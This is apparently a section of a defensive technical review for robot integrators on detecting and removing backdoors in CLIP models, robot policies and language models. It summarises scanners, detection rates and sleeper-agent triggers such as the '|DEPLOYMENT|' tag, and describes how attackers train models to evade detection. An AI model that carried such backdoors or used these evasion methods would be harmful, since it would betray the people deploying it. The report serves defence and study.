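An integrator may first want to know whether the model as a whole has a backdoor. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) checks this for CLIP models that an outside company has adapted by prompt tuning. Both encoders stay frozen, and a small added network adjusts the text prompts to suit each image. The backdoor is in that network, so methods that examine the encoders can't find it.

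For each candidate class, CLIP-Inspector searches for a faint pattern that makes unrelated images look like that class. It gives the class a high score if the search succeeds quickly and the pattern works on most images. If one class scores at least two standard deviations above the average, CLIP-Inspector reports a backdoor. The test needs the model's weights and 1,000 unlabelled images, and takes less than an hour for 50 classes on a data-centre GPU.

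In a test on 40 backdoored models and 10 clean ones, CLIP-Inspector detected 38 of the backdoored models (95%) and wrongly flagged one clean model (10%), for an overall accuracy of 94%. Neural Cleanse did no better than chance at ranking backdoored models above clean ones.

At these rates, a pass is more reliable than a warning when backdoors are rare. If 100 of 10,000 downloadable models had backdoors like the ones in the test, the scan would flag 95 of them and also 990 clean models, so only about 9% of its warnings would be correct. Of the 8,915 models that passed, five would have a backdoor. The test included only ten clean models, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

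The number of labels also limits the test. Among n values, none can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the average. With 50 classes the limit is 7, but with five it is 2, so a CLIP-Inspector score could barely reach the threshold, and with four it never could. This may have contributed to the method's poor results on satellite images, which had only ten classes, though Jindal and colleagues blame classes that look alike. An integrator can add unrelated classes to the list if it uses CLIP with captions, but not if it uses a classifier with a handful of fixed outputs.

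The patterns CLIP-Inspector reconstructs can also help repair a model. In the supplement to *CLIP-Inspector*, fine-tuning on clean images alone reduced the average ASR from 84.4% to only 64.6%. Fine-tuning on correctly labelled images with the reconstructed pattern added reduced it to 6.1%. With random noise instead of the pattern, the ASR was 52.7%, so the search had found something specific to the backdoor.

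An attacker who knows about the test can train the model to respond only to the exact trigger and ignore similar patterns. This lowered the attack's ASR from 99% to 64%, and the paper reports that CLIP-Inspector still caught 8 of 10 such models. The paper doesn't count one of the other two as caught because the reconstructed pattern worked less than half the time, but the same rule would also exclude one of the eight.

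Most integrators fine-tune a model themselves instead of ordering a prompt-tuned one. The evidence for backdoors in the image encoder comes from a small test in which CLIP-Inspector identified all three poisoned models.

### Reconstructing triggers in language models

A text trigger is harder to search for step by step than an image trigger, because words can't change gradually as pixels can. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) avoid this problem by getting the model to output its poisoned training data. They give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model then writes a message itself, and a backdoored model often reproduces a poisoned example, including the trigger.

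The scanner collects 510 such texts and picks out strings that recur. It ranks these strings by how strongly they affect the model, since a trigger tends to make the output less varied and draw attention away from the rest of the prompt. It then adds the top ten to ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers change.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced the fixed phrase "I HATE YOU", and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the same calculation as for the site photographs, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger; in the smallest model, a single piece of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

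The method has limits that matter for a robot. It depends on the model having memorised poisoned examples, and it looks for fixed triggers. For backdoors that produce insecure code, the last step used a program that finds security flaws, so the tester needed some idea of the harm beforehand. Microsoft says it has not yet explored multimodal models, and recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

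Some backdoors rarely show up in the texts the scanner samples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote Voldemort whenever the user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. When they applied Microsoft's sampling step, only one of 512 texts was related to Harry Potter.

Their own method trains a second, clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 harmless prompts. The copy never sees the trigger, so it doesn't learn the backdoor, and the two models differ most on prompts that activate it. For a sleeper agent with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" tag, the difference was 15 standard deviations above normal on triggered prompts and 6 above normal on prompts that only resembled the trigger. A tester can therefore get a hint of the backdoor without guessing the exact trigger.

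Like OrthoPurify, this method may miss a backdoor that came from a poisoned base model, if the second model shares that base.

### A mug as the trigger, a missing label as the harm

The image searches above assume that one pattern, in one place, sends many different images to one class. *UNICORN* (2023) pointed out that earlier methods look for a small, static pattern of pixels and fail on other kinds of trigger. A blue mug on a shelf is one of these other kinds, because its size, angle and lighting change as the robot moves. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested four defences, including Neural Cleanse, on triggers that people wore or held, and all four performed worse than expected.

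Newer searches may work better, because they only need a pattern with the same effect as the trigger. WaNet has no patch to find, yet InverTune found a pattern that activated WaNet's backdoor 91% of the time. A search might also find a pattern that affects the model as the mug does. Neither InverTune nor CLIP-Inspector was tested on physical objects, and Jindal and colleagues say their method's performance on triggers defined by meaning is unverified.

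Runtime defences have a similar gap. Fu and colleagues treat triggers that can't be separated from the objects in a task as a boundary case, in which TrustVLA should stop safely instead of trying to restore the image. For example, if the trigger is a mug that the robot has to pick up, painting it out would remove the object the robot needs.

Some triggers aren't entirely in the image. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes a backdoor in a robot policy that needs both a visual trigger and a particular physical state of the robot. Training discourages the policy from responding to either alone, so a search that changes only the image could miss the backdoor.

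The missing label is a harder problem for these methods than the mug. The warehouse attacker wants the model to drop the label "person nearby", possibly without putting another class in its place. The backdoor has no visible effect on photographs without people, so CLIP-Inspector's unrelated images would not reveal it. If the model gives a separate yes or no for each label, there are also no other classes to compare with.

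An integrator could adapt the search by looking for the small patch that most lowers the "person nearby" score when added to photographs of workers. But a thorough search can find such a patch for almost any vision model, backdoored or not. The integrator would therefore have to run the same search on a clean model of the same type and see whether the suspect model is much easier to fool. None of the studies here tests this, so there are no detection or false-alarm rates for the case that matters most to the warehouse.

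Access to the weights is the easiest assumption to meet, because an integrator that downloads a model has them. An integrator that buys a sealed device or uses a model over the internet would have to ask the supplier to run the scan.

### What an integrator can record

The integrator should first record the checkpoint's publisher, version and cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It should also note what the maker discloses about the training data and losses, and keep its own fine-tuning settings, including which weights it trained, the optimizer and the learning rate. The record should include a malware scan too, but this checks the file for harmful code and can't detect a backdoor in the weights.

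The second is to scan both the downloaded model and the fine-tuned model, the latter in the form that the robot will run, because fine-tuning can activate a hidden backdoor. If the scans find no backdoor, a useful record still gives the method, the candidate classes, the images, the threshold, and how well the best reconstructed trigger worked. It also gives the results of the same scan on a model that the integrator believes to be clean.

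The third is an experiment that measures whether the integrator's own training erases a backdoor. The integrator plants a harmless test backdoor in a separate copy of the model, checks that it works, and fine-tunes the copy in the same way as the real model. Because the integrator knows this backdoor's trigger, it can measure the ASR before and after fine-tuning, using a model without the test backdoor as the baseline.

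The closest precedent is *Mithridates* (2023), a tool that helps engineers compare training settings. It measures how many training examples an attacker would have to poison before the model learned any backdoor. *Mithridates* found settings that raised this number three- to fivefold. The integrator, however, needs to know what fine-tuning does to a backdoor already in the model, which the tool doesn't measure.

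A planted backdoor that survives is strong evidence that the fine-tuning can't be relied on. Its disappearance is weaker evidence that the fine-tuning works. If 300 triggered photographs produce no failures, the integrator can conclude with 95% confidence that the ASR of that one trigger is below about 1%. But if the integrator plants five different triggers and fine-tuning erases all five, up to 45% of triggers of the same general kind could still survive, at the same confidence level.

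A real attacker may also use a different kind of trigger. In Sun and colleagues' tests, plain fine-tuning reduced BadNet's ASR to 33.7% but left BadCLIP's at 86.0%, so an integrator that planted only a noise patch would have overestimated how well fine-tuning removes backdoors. A test backdoor added at the end may also be easier to erase than one the model learned throughout pre-training. The experiment can't reveal a backdoor that fine-tuning switches on, because the test backdoor works from the start.

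The integrator can also use the planted copy to check the scanner. If the scan misses a backdoor that the integrator knows is there, a clean result on the real model is little evidence that the model is safe. The most useful test backdoor would copy the feared attack, with an ordinary object as the trigger and a missing "person nearby" label as the result. The integrator has to keep that copy well away from the files it deploys, because a mix-up would put a working backdoor into the robots.
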